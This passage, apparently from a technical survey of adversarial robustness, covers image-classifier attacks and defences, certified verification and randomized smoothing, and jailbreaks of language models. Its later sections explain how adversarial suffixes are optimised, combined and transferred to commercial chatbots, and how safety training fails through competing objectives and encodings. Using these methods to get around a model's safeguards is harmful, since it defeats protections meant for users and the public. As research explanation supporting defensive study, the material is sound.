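Training on one-step attacks to save money can work, but it can also cause a worse failure. RobustBench lists a small network trained quickly with this method at 43.2% robust accuracy, almost the same as Mądry and colleagues' much larger one. With a larger perturbation budget, however, one-step training can collapse. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a network trained with the fast gradient sign method at a budget of 12/255 classified 80.2% of clean images correctly and none under AutoAttack. It had learned to withstand the one-step attack but not other perturbations within the same budget. Adding noise to the images before the step raised robust accuracy to 30.2% but lowered clean accuracy by 18 points.

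The robustness of language models also depends on the attack used in training. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) describes adversarial training of language models that classify messages as spam or not spam. The goal was to reduce the success rate of a strong attack, which searches for text to add to the message, to 10%. Models of every size missed this goal when they trained on an attack that added random text. When they trained on the strong attack, larger models reached the goal with less computation relative to their original training. This trend is more encouraging than the one for images, but the task has only two classes, and the same attack was used for training and testing.

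### Changes outside the training budget

Adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. On CIFAR-10, an L2 limit of 0.5 lets an attacker change 16 colour values by about 32/255 each, four times the usual L-infinity limit. Huang and colleagues list a WideResNet-70-16 trained against L-infinity attacks that keeps 69.8% accuracy under L2 attacks of this size. Wu and colleagues report 85.0% for a network of the same design trained against L2 attacks. The first network still has considerable protection against L2 attacks, but its accuracy is about 15 points lower than that of the network trained against them.

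Real attackers can also rotate an image, shift its colours or combine several changes. *Auto-ART* (2026) attacks ten networks from RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list under three norms, and reports that testing under only one can miss a network's worst failures, even if attackers make only small pixel changes.

An average can also hide weak points within the perturbation budget. To look for them, Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, planted mislabelled images in the training data. They chose the 1% of CIFAR-10 training images that seemed closest to a decision boundary and gave each the label of the most likely wrong class. After adversarial training, they searched for a perturbation of at most 8/255 that would make the network predict the original label. They succeeded on 91.1% of the planted images whose wrong labels the network had learned,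 while ordinary targeted attacks succeeded on 36.8% of normal images.

The comparison exaggerates the weakness, because the original label is correct and the rest of the training data supports it. An attacker who cannot alter the training data would not usually find such easy targets. But the result shows that a network can resist most attacks and still have regions where very small changes are enough for an attack to succeed.

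### Whether robustness must cost accuracy

Robust networks usually make more mistakes on ordinary images. Bunzel compared them with ordinarily trained networks of the same design and found that their accuracy on these images was lower by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. A deployed robust network has this lower accuracy even if nobody attacks it.

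In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras and colleagues constructed a problem in which no training method can avoid the loss of accuracy. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. There are also d weak features, each with a mean of 3y/√d and random noise with a standard deviation of 1. If d is 3,072, as in a CIFAR-10 image, the sign of any one weak feature matches the label only about 52% of the time.

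The average of the weak features still has a mean of 3y/√d, but its standard deviation shrinks to 1/√d. The mean is therefore three standard deviations from zero on the correct side, and the sign of the average is right 99.9% of the time. If an attacker can change every feature by up to 6/√d, or about 0.11, they can shift each weak feature towards the other class. The mean of the average then becomes −3y/√d, and accuracy falls to about 0.1%. A change of that size cannot turn the strong feature from +1 into −1, so a classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack.

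No combination of the features avoids this. When an input with label +1 and a strong feature of +1 is attacked, its weak features look exactly like those of class −1. A classifier must therefore treat it the same as an ordinary input of class −1 whose strong feature is wrong. To be right on nearly all ordinary inputs, the classifier has to answer −1, which makes it wrong on the attacked ones. A classifier with an error rate of r on ordinary inputs can have a robust accuracy of at most 19r. At 99% ordinary accuracy, for example, robust accuracy cannot exceed 19%.

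The weak features are what Ilyas and colleagues call non-robust features, and adversarial training improves robustness here by dropping them. The conclusion depends on a budget large enough to make inputs of one class look like inputs of the other. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang and colleagues tested whether the usual budgets are that large for real images. In four image datasets, the distance between images from different classes was much larger than those budgets. On CIFAR-10, the closest pair from different classes differed by about 0.21 in the L-infinity norm, nearly seven times the usual budget of 8/255.

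If classes are that far apart, a classifier that is both accurate and robust must exist. It could give each input the label of the nearest image, and changing the input by less than half the gap between classes would not change its label. But this method requires every image in each class, including those outside the training set. With only the training photographs, it mislabels many new images. Because such a classifier exists, Yang and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to existing training methods rather than to the images.

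Results on CIFAR-10 partly support them. Clean accuracy has risen from 87.1% for Mądry and colleagues' network to 95.8% for Wu and colleagues', and robust accuracy has risen from 44.0% to 75.0%. The newer network is also more accurate on clean images than the network Mądry and colleagues trained in the ordinary way. It still trails the best ordinary networks, which reach 99.5% on clean images, so training has not yet produced the classifier that Yang and colleagues proved to exist.

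### How many examples and parameters robustness needs

One reason may be a shortage of data. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied two classes whose inputs form round Gaussian clouds around opposite centres. They set the noise level so that one training example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, then asked how many a robust classifier needs.

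Suppose each input has 10,000 values. The centre of one class has +1 or −1 in each position, the centre of the other class has the opposite signs, and the noise in each value has a standard deviation of 5. A learner with one example can use its values directly as the weights of a linear classifier. Most of each weight is noise, but the useful parts add up across the 10,000 values while the noise largely cancels, so the classifier is right over 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every value by 0.25 can choose the direction of each change according to the sign of its weight, so that the noise in the weights adds up too. Accuracy then falls to about 50%. If the learner averages four examples, the noise in the weights halves, and accuracy under the same attack returns to over 99.9%.

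The gap grows with the number of values in each input, d. Schmidt and colleagues let the noise grow with the fourth root of d, a rate at which one example is still enough for ordinary accuracy. The number of examples needed for robustness then grows roughly with √d, so inputs with 16 times as many values need about four times as many examples. This lower limit applies to any learning method, but only for data of this form.

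Real classes may be better separated than Gaussian clouds, which overlap. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) shows that even when classes are separated enough for a linear classifier to be perfectly accurate and robust, the number of examples needed for robust learning can grow with d, while the number needed for ordinary learning does not. The extra requirement disappears if the budget is much smaller than the distance between the classes. Yang and colleagues' measurements suggest that CIFAR-10 might meet this condition, but the result also assumes that a linear classifier can separate the classes, and none does so well on CIFAR-10.

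Robust networks may also need more parameters. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, studied networks that fit n training examples with d values each. Roughly n parameters are enough to fit the examples, but about nd are needed to fit them smoothly, so that a small change to the input causes only a small change in the output. With p parameters, the steepest slope of the network's output must be at least on the order of √(nd/p).

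The proof assumes that the labels are noisy and that the network fits them more closely than the noise should allow. It also assumes a limit on the size of the weights, and isoperimetry, a form of the concentration of measure behind the theorems about spheres and cubes. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) finds that without isoperimetry, about n parameters may be enough for some data. The original proof measures the network's fit by squared error, but *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes later work that extends the result to common classification losses.

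CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, so nd is about 154 million. The largest WideResNets have more parameters than that and are still fragile. If photographs of a class vary in only 10 to 20 dimensions, as Salvatore and colleagues estimated, the requirement falls to a million parameters or fewer, which most image networks exceed. The law may explain why Mądry and colleagues' small networks failed, but meeting its requirement does not make a network robust. The law gives the minimum number of parameters needed to fit the training data smoothly, and training may not find a smooth fit or may find one that works poorly on new images.

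### KataGo and attacks that keep changing

With images, the defender can at least specify in advance which changes an attacker may make, and PGD can search among them during training. In Go, the attacker can play any legal sequence of moves, so the defender cannot list the attacks or limit them with a norm.

KataGo is a Go program that plays far better than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program to beat KataGo by playing repeatedly against a fixed copy of it. The second program learned an adversarial policy, a way of playing that exploits one opponent's mistakes and may be poor against anyone else. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

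The most effective attack, called cyclic, leads KataGo to surround a small group of the attacker's stones with a ring of its own. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo does not recognise the danger until it is too late, although a good human player would see it. The attack can succeed even when KataGo's search makes ten million visits to possible positions before each move, so more computation does not reliably help. One of the researchers learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help and beat several superhuman Go programs.

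KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from such attacks to its training, which helped against the attacks they knew about. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), by Tseng and colleagues, reports that newly trained cyclic attackers still beat the retrained program in most games.

Tseng and colleagues then examined three defences. The first was the developers' training on hand-built positions. The second alternated many times between training a new attacker against the latest defender and training a new defender against that attacker. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the network's design. Some of these defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood a new attacker trained against it.

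Most of the successful new attacks were again variations on the ring. The programs had learned to handle the versions in their training games, but not to judge surrounded rings in general. Go should be a favourable case for adversarial training, because the rules never change and developers can generate as many games as they have the computing power to run. Language models trained on a fixed collection of attacks must handle a far larger set of possible inputs.

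## Proving that no small change can succeed

KataGo's defences stopped known attacks and then lost to new ones. A certificate removes this uncertainty for one input at a time. It is a proof that no change within a stated set, however an attacker might find it, alters the model's answer. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives the formal version. For a network Φ, a set of inputs X and a set of unwanted outputs S, a verifier must show that

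Φ(x′) ∉ S for every x′ in X.

For an image classifier, X usually contains every image within the perturbation budget of a photograph, and S contains every output that gives another label the highest score.

Attacks give an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and certificates give a lower bound. Suppose that, out of 100 test images, a network still classifies 60 correctly under the strongest attack, and a verifier proves that no small change can succeed on 35 of those. The certified accuracy is then 35%, and the true robust accuracy is between 35% and 60%, because the other 25 of the 60 images are undecided.

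In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) distinguish exact methods, which settle every case if given enough time, from conservative ones, which may fail to find a proof even when the input is safe. Exact verification is NP-hard, and every known exact method can take exponentially longer as the network grows.

### Bounds through one neuron

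The simplest conservative method computes the range of values that each neuron can take. Suppose an image has two pixels, both at 0.5, and the budget is 0.1, so each pixel can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. A neuron computes 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.3 and outputs zero if the total is negative. The total is lowest when x₁ is 0.4 and x₂ is 0.6, which gives −0.1, and highest when x₁ is 0.6 and x₂ is 0.4, which gives 0.5. The neuron's output therefore lies between 0 and 0.5. The verifier does this for every neuron in a layer, passes the ranges to the next layer, and ends with a range for each label's score. If the correct label's lowest possible score exceeds every other label's highest, this proves that no change within the budget can make the network choose a different label.

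The range is exact for this neuron, but ranges become too wide in later layers because the method ignores that neurons share the same inputs. Let one neuron compute a = x₁ + x₂, which lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and another compute b = x₁ + 0.5x₂, which lies between 0.6 and 0.9. If a neuron in the next layer computes a − b, subtracting the ranges gives −0.1 to 0.6. But a − b equals 0.5x₂, which stays between 0.2 and 0.3. The computed range is seven times too wide, and the verifier cannot prove that the result is positive although it always is. The next layer starts from this wide range and usually widens it further.

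*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes the zonotope, a representation that keeps track of shared inputs. Each value is expressed as a centre plus multiples of unknowns that lie between −1 and 1. Here x₁ = 0.5 + 0.1e₁ and x₂ = 0.5 + 0.1e₂, so a = 1 + 0.1e₁ + 0.1e₂ and b = 0.75 + 0.1e₁ + 0.05e₂. The e₁ terms cancel in a − b, leaving 0.25 + 0.05e₂, which gives the exact range of 0.2 to 0.3.

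The bounds are still somewhat loose at neurons that the attacker can switch on or off, such as the first one above. The output of such a neuron has a kink at zero, so the verifier encloses it between two straight lines, and the gap between them adds error. The best verifiers reduce this error with branch and bound, which splits the problem into one case where the neuron's total is negative and one where it is positive. The neuron is exactly linear in each case. Twenty such neurons can produce over a million cases, so verifiers often run out of time.

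### What current verifiers can settle

An annual competition compares verifiers on hardware of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) ranked seven tools on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. α,β-CROWN, which combines straight-line bounds with branch and bound, placed first, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT.

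α,β-CROWN won again a year later. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 regular problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

These totals include many small networks. The table shows how α,β-CROWN did on five of the benchmarks.

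| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Problems settled |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance, 5 inputs | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| ImageNet classifier VGG16 | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| CIFAR-100 convolutional networks | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| CIFAR-10 vision transformers, budget 1/255 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Networks trained for certification, mostly hard cases | not listed | 38 of 60 |

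The VGG16 result is weaker than it looks, because some of its problems let the attacker change only a single pixel. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG16, and their budget is an eighth of the usual one. The benchmark's designers also removed the images that a simple method could verify, so the figure understates how often verification works on these networks. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. But the organisers penalised it ten times on other benchmarks for wrong answers or missing counterexamples, and this benchmark contains few counterexamples that could expose a false proof.

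Many verifiers also treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round the results. An input extremely close to a decision boundary can therefore get a different label from the one in the proof.

Developers can make proofs easier by training a network so that its bounds stay tight. One such CIFAR-10 network in the competition classifies 57.2% of clean images correctly and has a certified accuracy of 35.5% at the usual L-infinity budget of 8/255. The verifier ran out of time on only 1.3% of the test images, so the network's true robust accuracy is at most 36.8%, and a better verifier could raise the certified accuracy only slightly. Wu and colleagues' adversarially trained network classified 75.0% of images correctly under attack at the same budget, but that figure is not proven.

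### Limiting how fast the scores can change

Another approach builds the guarantee into the network. If a two-class score f(x) can change by at most K (a Lipschitz constant) for each unit of L2 distance, no perturbation smaller than |f(x)|/K can change its sign. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain that running such a network once is enough to get a certificate.

The usual bound on K is the product of the layers' constants. Ten layers that can each double a distance give a bound of 1,024, so a score of 5 certifies a radius of only 0.005. The true K is often much smaller, because the direction that one layer stretches most is rarely the one that the next stretches most. Designers therefore use orthogonal matrices, which preserve distances, to keep the bound at 1. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this design to between one and two billion parameters.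 At an L2 radius of 1, its networks raised certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to eight percentage points over earlier Lipschitz networks.

### Adding noise and taking a vote

Cohen and colleagues avoid analysing the network at all. Their method, randomised smoothing, makes many copies of an image, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. If a noisy copy gets the top label with probability p and the runner-up with probability q, no perturbation with an L2 size below

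R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

can change the result. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normally distributed quantity stays below with probability p. Since q is at most 1 − p, R is at least σ · Φ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.326, so the certified radius is about 1.16.

A perturbation δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. Cohen and colleagues showed that the worst possible classifier with a given p has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. Under that classifier, the share of copies with the top label falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), where Φ converts standard deviations into a probability. In the example, a shift of 0.5 lowers the share from 99% to 91%, a shift of 1 to 63%, and a shift of 1.16 to 50%. With any other classifier that has the same p, the share is at least this high, so the guarantee holds for a network of any size or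 design.

The same guarantee is tiny in L-infinity terms. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Changing each by t gives an L2 size of t × √150,528, or about 388t, so a radius of 1.16 covers changes of up to 0.003 to every value, or 0.76/255, which is less than one step in an ordinary image file. The radius also covers larger changes to fewer values. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from p and q alone.

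### How the number of samples caps the radius

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues use n noisy copies to calculate a lower bound that holds with 99.9% confidence. Even if every copy gets the same label, this bound is only 0.001^(1/n), which limits the radius. The table gives the limit for σ = 0.5.

| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Lower bound on p | Largest certified radius |
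|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |

Increasing the noise level σ raises the limit proportionally but makes the copies harder to classify. Certifying one ImageNet photograph with 100,000 copies took 110 seconds. A prediction without a certified radius needed 100 copies and 0.15 seconds, but the system abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. An attacker who cannot change the label may still force abstentions by making the vote closer.

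### Removing the noise first

Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy ones. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) used a diffusion model to remove the noise from each copy, then gave the cleaned copy to an ordinary classifier. The proof still applies because the diffusion model and the classifier together count as one classifier. A single cleaning step worked better than the usual long sequence, perhaps because each further step adds noise and destroys information about the original.

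The table compares certified accuracy on ImageNet, with accuracy on unattacked images in brackets.

| L2 radius | Cohen and colleagues | Carlini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% (67%) | 71.1% (82.8%) |
| 1.0 | 37% (57%) | 54.3% (77.1%) |
| 2.0 | 19% (57%) | 29.5% (60.0%) |
| 3.0 | 12% (44%) | 13.1% (60.0%) |

The gain nearly disappears at a radius of 3, where another earlier method reached 23.4%. The classifier that Carlini and colleagues used gets 88.6% of ordinary images right without noise, so even the smallest radius lowers clean accuracy by about six points. Cleaning and classifying each image took 1.5 seconds, so the 10,000 copies used to certify one photograph would take about four hours on one processor.

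On CIFAR-10, their best certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was 65.5%, while Wu and colleagues' network had 85.0% accuracy under attack at the same radius. Part of such gaps comes from the proof. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) finds that estimates that also use the network's Lipschitz constant are closer to measured robustness.

Later work keeps the same basic design. Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, adapt the cleaning to each input and improve both certified and ordinary accuracy on ImageNet. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) addresses the mismatch between cleaned images and the classifier's training images. Training on the hardest cases raised certified accuracy on MNIST from 89.8% to 92.0% at a radius of 1.25.

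### Changes that the proof leaves out

Every certificate covers only the changes it specifies. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports a CIFAR-10 network with a certified accuracy of 42.5% at an L2 radius of 108/255, or about 0.42. Its accuracy fell to 21.0% under L-infinity attacks with a budget of 8/255. These figures are consistent because an attack that uses this whole budget has an L2 size of about 1.7, which is outside the certified radius. A certificate for small pixel changes also does not cover stickers on a stop sign or a rotated photograph.

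A certificate also proves only that the answer stays the same, so a wrong answer can be certified. Sometimes the answer should change because the attacked image now looks like another class, as happened with some of Bartoldson and colleagues' images. A network certified for those changes would have to keep the old label.

### Certifying language-model safeguards

For language models, even writing down the set of changes is difficult. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with length, and that a verifier that can only query the model may have to try them all. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens.

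Bound propagation avoids this enumeration by working on the numbers inside the model, but so far only on a small scale. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies properties of single attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, in GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. The 2026 competition included classifiers with about 4,000 parameters that screen sentences, for example to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. A language model had already turned each sentence into 30 numbers, and the verifier had to account for every point in a box containing several rewordings of the sentence. The best tools produced proofs for 418 of the 1,080 cases and counterexamples for the other 662. The proofs do not cover rewordings that fall outside the box.

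*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) applies a similar method to toxic-text classifiers built on models as large as Llama-3.1-8B. It defines harmful regions in the model's internal representation and checks whether the classifier flags every point in them. Every classifier tested provably failed to flag some of these points. However, such a point may not correspond to any text that a person could write.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) works with full-size models, but only on one fixed prompt at a time. It computes a lower bound on the probability of a harmful reply, which can show that a prompt is dangerous but not that it is safe.

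SmoothLLM, described in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, adapts smoothing to text. It randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a vote on the replies. If each of ten copies independently resists a jailbreak with probability 0.8, at least half of them resist with probability 99.4%. SmoothLLM's certificate assumes that an attack always fails once a certain number of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) finds that this rarely holds, because success rates fall gradually as more characters change. It replaces the assumption with a failure probability estimated from known attacks, but that probability may be different for a new attack.

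In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) remove random tokens instead, while keeping the fixed parts of the prompt. Suppose each copy keeps 10 of 100 tokens and the attacker has changed 3. About 73% of the copies then contain none of the changed tokens, so the attacker cannot affect their votes. On Llama-3, the defence cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks from 84.2% to 1.2% and kept 94.1% of the model's usefulness on harmless requests. The certificate covers only a limited number of changed tokens, and a jailbreak that rewrites the whole request can exceed any such limit.

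## Adversarial inputs to language models and agents

A language model reads text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so an attacker has to replace, add or remove whole tokens and can't make tiny changes like brightening a pixel slightly. The model looks up a list of numbers for each token. If an attacker adjusted those numbers by following the gradient, as in an image attack, the resulting list would almost always belong to no token, so nobody could type it.

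Researchers also have no agreed measure of how small a change to a text is. The number of changed words is a poor measure of the change in meaning, because adding "not" reverses a sentence's meaning and a paraphrase can keep the meaning while changing every word. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, note that people can nearly always see that a token has changed. Researchers who attack text classifiers have therefore set other limits, such as allowing only synonyms. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) limits how unusual the text may be, measured by how common its short word sequences are in a large collection of writing. Against safety-trained models, attacks within this limit succeeded less often for the same amount of computation.

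The attack in *Adversarial Tokenization* (2025) comes closest to an invisible change, because it keeps every character the same and changes only how the text is split into tokens. Someone typing into an ordinary chat window does not control that split.

### Jailbreaks as adversarial examples

Like an adversarial image, a jailbreak changes the model's response without changing how a person would judge the request. Jailbreaks need no perturbation budget, and the attacker may write anything, because, as Zou and colleagues point out, nothing a user adds to a harmful request should make a harmful reply acceptable. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) treats jailbreaks and prompt injections as instances of a problem that researchers had already studied in images for a decade.

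Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) emphasise in *Jailbroken* that an image attack makes a network err, whereas a jailbreak brings out an ability that the model has but its developer didn't want it to use. The same jailbreak also often works on many requests, and people can usually understand it. Unlike the label for a picture of a panda, which everyone agrees on, the right reply to a request depends on a policy. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* that human evaluators often struggled to agree on whether a reply broke the rules.

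Some jailbreaks resemble adversarial images more closely than others. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) contrasts strings optimised by a program with fluent requests whose meaning is the attack. The optimised strings are similar to image perturbations. They usually look like nonsense, and their success rate falls below 1% when 10% of their characters are edited. The fluent requests have no clear counterpart among small pixel changes, and a defender can't make them harmless by deleting a short part.

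### Harmless wording that changes the answer

Changes to a prompt's wording can also alter a language model's answers when nobody is attacking it. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews measurements of this, including a study by Mizrahi and colleagues of 20 models on 39 tasks, with 6.5 million test instances. Paraphrasing the instructions changed the models' scores and even their ranking. In another study, by Cao and colleagues, Llama-2-70B-chat, a model from 2023, scored only 9.4% with the worst wording and 45 percentage points more with the best. It scored higher on average than the 7-billion-parameter version, but its scores varied slightly more between wordings. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) describes tests on 11 classification tasks in which adding a space or a polite phrase changed some predictions.

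*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) uses a Taylor expansion, the same kind of approximation behind the fast gradient sign method, to explain why two sentences with the same meaning can produce different outputs. The sentences are different points in the model's input space, and the output can change between them if the gradient is large in the direction from one to the other.

Part of the measured sensitivity to wording comes from the scoring. A program that looks for the exact answer "B" will mark "the second option" as wrong. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models, including some from the GPT and Gemini families, on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. When another language model judged the answers, scores varied much less between templates and the ranking of the models became more stable. Newer models therefore seem less sensitive to wording than the Llama-2 results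 suggest, although some variation remained.

Any remaining sensitivity to wording helps an attacker, who needs only one wording that works. Zou and colleagues' automated attack on GPT-3.5 failed for some harmful requests. One member of their team then had 30 seconds to reword each one, and nearly all of the reworded requests succeeded.

### Searching over text and over pixels

In early 2023, automated attacks on chatbots mostly failed, and it was unclear whether the models were robust or the attacks were weak. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tried to make Vicuna, an open chatbot with some safety training, produce a toxic phrase. They used two of the best text-search methods, and neither succeeded in more than 8% of tests.

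They then tested the same methods on problems known to have a solution. They built each problem by trying up to a million token sequences on GPT-2 until one made the model produce a very unlikely next token. The better search method solved only 11.1% of these problems and the other solved 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens to work with, the methods solved only 30.6% and 9.5%. The failures against Vicuna were therefore weak evidence that it was robust.

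Images let the attacker avoid this problem. A multimodal model, which accepts both pictures and text, uses a vision encoder to turn a picture into lists of numbers, which it passes to the language model along with the lists for the text tokens. Pixels are nearly continuous, so small changes to them can produce lists that don't match any token. The attacker can also compute the gradient from the reply back to the pixels. Carlini and colleagues did this with PGD and produced the toxic phrase every time on three open multimodal models. The perturbations were small, and LLaVA needed changes about three to five times smaller than the other two models did. The attack in *Jailbreak in pieces* (2023) needed access only to the vision encoder. Many developers use a public encoder such as CLIP, so keeping the language model secret may not protect it.

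Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better search method would break text-only models too. A month later, Zou and colleagues published one. Their program adds a string of tokens, called a suffix, to the end of a harmful request. It searches for a suffix that makes the model likely to begin its reply by agreeing, because a model that has begun to comply usually continues.

The gradient shows roughly how the loss would change if one token replaced another. This estimate is unreliable because a whole token is a large step, so the program uses it only to shortlist replacements. It then runs the model on a sample from the shortlist, keeps the best replacement, and repeats. The program can find a universal suffix by searching with several requests at once, much like the universal perturbations that work on most images. A single suffix optimised on 25 requests made Llama-2-7B-Chat comply with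 84% of 100 new ones, compared with 35% for the best earlier method.

According to Nasr and colleagues, optimising an adversarial suffix of 20 tokens takes 500 steps of 512 model queries each, or 256,000 queries. Even so, they consider gradient attacks on text unreliable, and skilled people routinely do better. With images, by contrast, a simple program finds perturbations far more effectively than any person could. A language model defence that has withstood only gradient attacks has therefore not been tested against the strongest available attacker.

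### Transfer to commercial models

The suffixes also worked on models whose parameters the researchers could not see. Zou and colleagues optimised them on Vicuna and Guanaco, open models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and then used 388 harmful requests to test them on commercial models. The table gives the share of requests that succeeded. The last column counts a request as successful if any of four suffixes worked.

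| Model | No attack | Best short suffix | Any suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| PaLM-2 | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

The rates for PaLM-2 are somewhat generous, because the researchers generated eight replies to each request and counted it if any of them complied.

Zou and colleagues suspect that transfer to GPT-3.5 was so high because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's replies. Attacks on images also transfer better when one network was trained on the other's outputs. This cannot be the whole explanation, since the suffixes also transferred well to Google's PaLM-2. Models trained on similar text may share some weaknesses. Running the search for too long made transfer worse, apparently because the suffix became tailored to peculiarities of the open models.

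These figures are for models from 2023, and the researchers told the developers about the attack before publishing it, so the original suffixes have probably stopped working. But the results show that attacks prepared on small open substitute models can work on commercial language models, not only on image classifiers.

### Why safety training leaves gaps

Developers first train a language model to predict text from a vast collection, then train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Wei and colleagues trace jailbreaks to two problems with this process.

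"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" attributes some successful attacks to competing objectives. The model has learned to follow instructions and continue text plausibly as well as to refuse, and an attacker can write a request in which refusing conflicts with those other goals. In one such attack, the prompt restricted how GPT-4 could word its reply, and GPT-4 complied with 8 of 32 harmful requests. With the restrictions reversed, it complied with none.

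The second is mismatched generalisation. The original training covers far more kinds of text than the safety training, so a model may understand a request in a form it never learned to refuse. This can leave a more capable model open to attacks that its predecessor couldn't understand. When Wei and colleagues wrote the requests in a text encoding, GPT-4 complied with 34% of them, while the less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with only 3%, mainly because it couldn't read the encoding.

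Combining techniques worked much better than using them separately. The strongest combination succeeded on 94% of the requests to GPT-4, and every request succeeded with at least one of 28 methods. Claude v1.3 had apparently been trained against role-play attacks and resisted all of them in the test, but it also refused a harmless question in the same format, which suggests that it had learned to recognise the format rather than the harm. Other methods still succeeded against it on every request. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) returned to the second explanation and tested whether techniques that a model resists individually can succeed together.

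Wei and colleagues conclude that making models larger will not by itself solve either problem. Competing objectives come from what the training rewards, and a more capable model has more abilities for safety training to cover. They argue that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, because a weaker filter cannot detect a request that it cannot decode. Their evidence is indirect because they could see the commercial models' replies but not their internal workings.

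Interpretability researchers, who study the internal activity of networks, have since looked for the point where refusal fails. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) examines reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Many poorly aligned models correctly identified a harmful request, and an internal signal associated with refusal stayed strong through most of the reasoning but dropped sharply just before the answer. This looks more like competing objectives than a failure to understand, unlike the panda case, where the network misclassified the image. Recognition can also fail. *In-Context Representation Hijacking* (2025) reports that the surrounding text can change what a harmless word stands for inside a model.

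### Instructions and data in one channel

Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives instructions and data as one sequence of tokens. When an agent summarises a web page, for example, that sequence contains the developer's instructions, the user's request and the page. Markers can show where the page begins, but the model processes the markers and the page in the same way as everything else.

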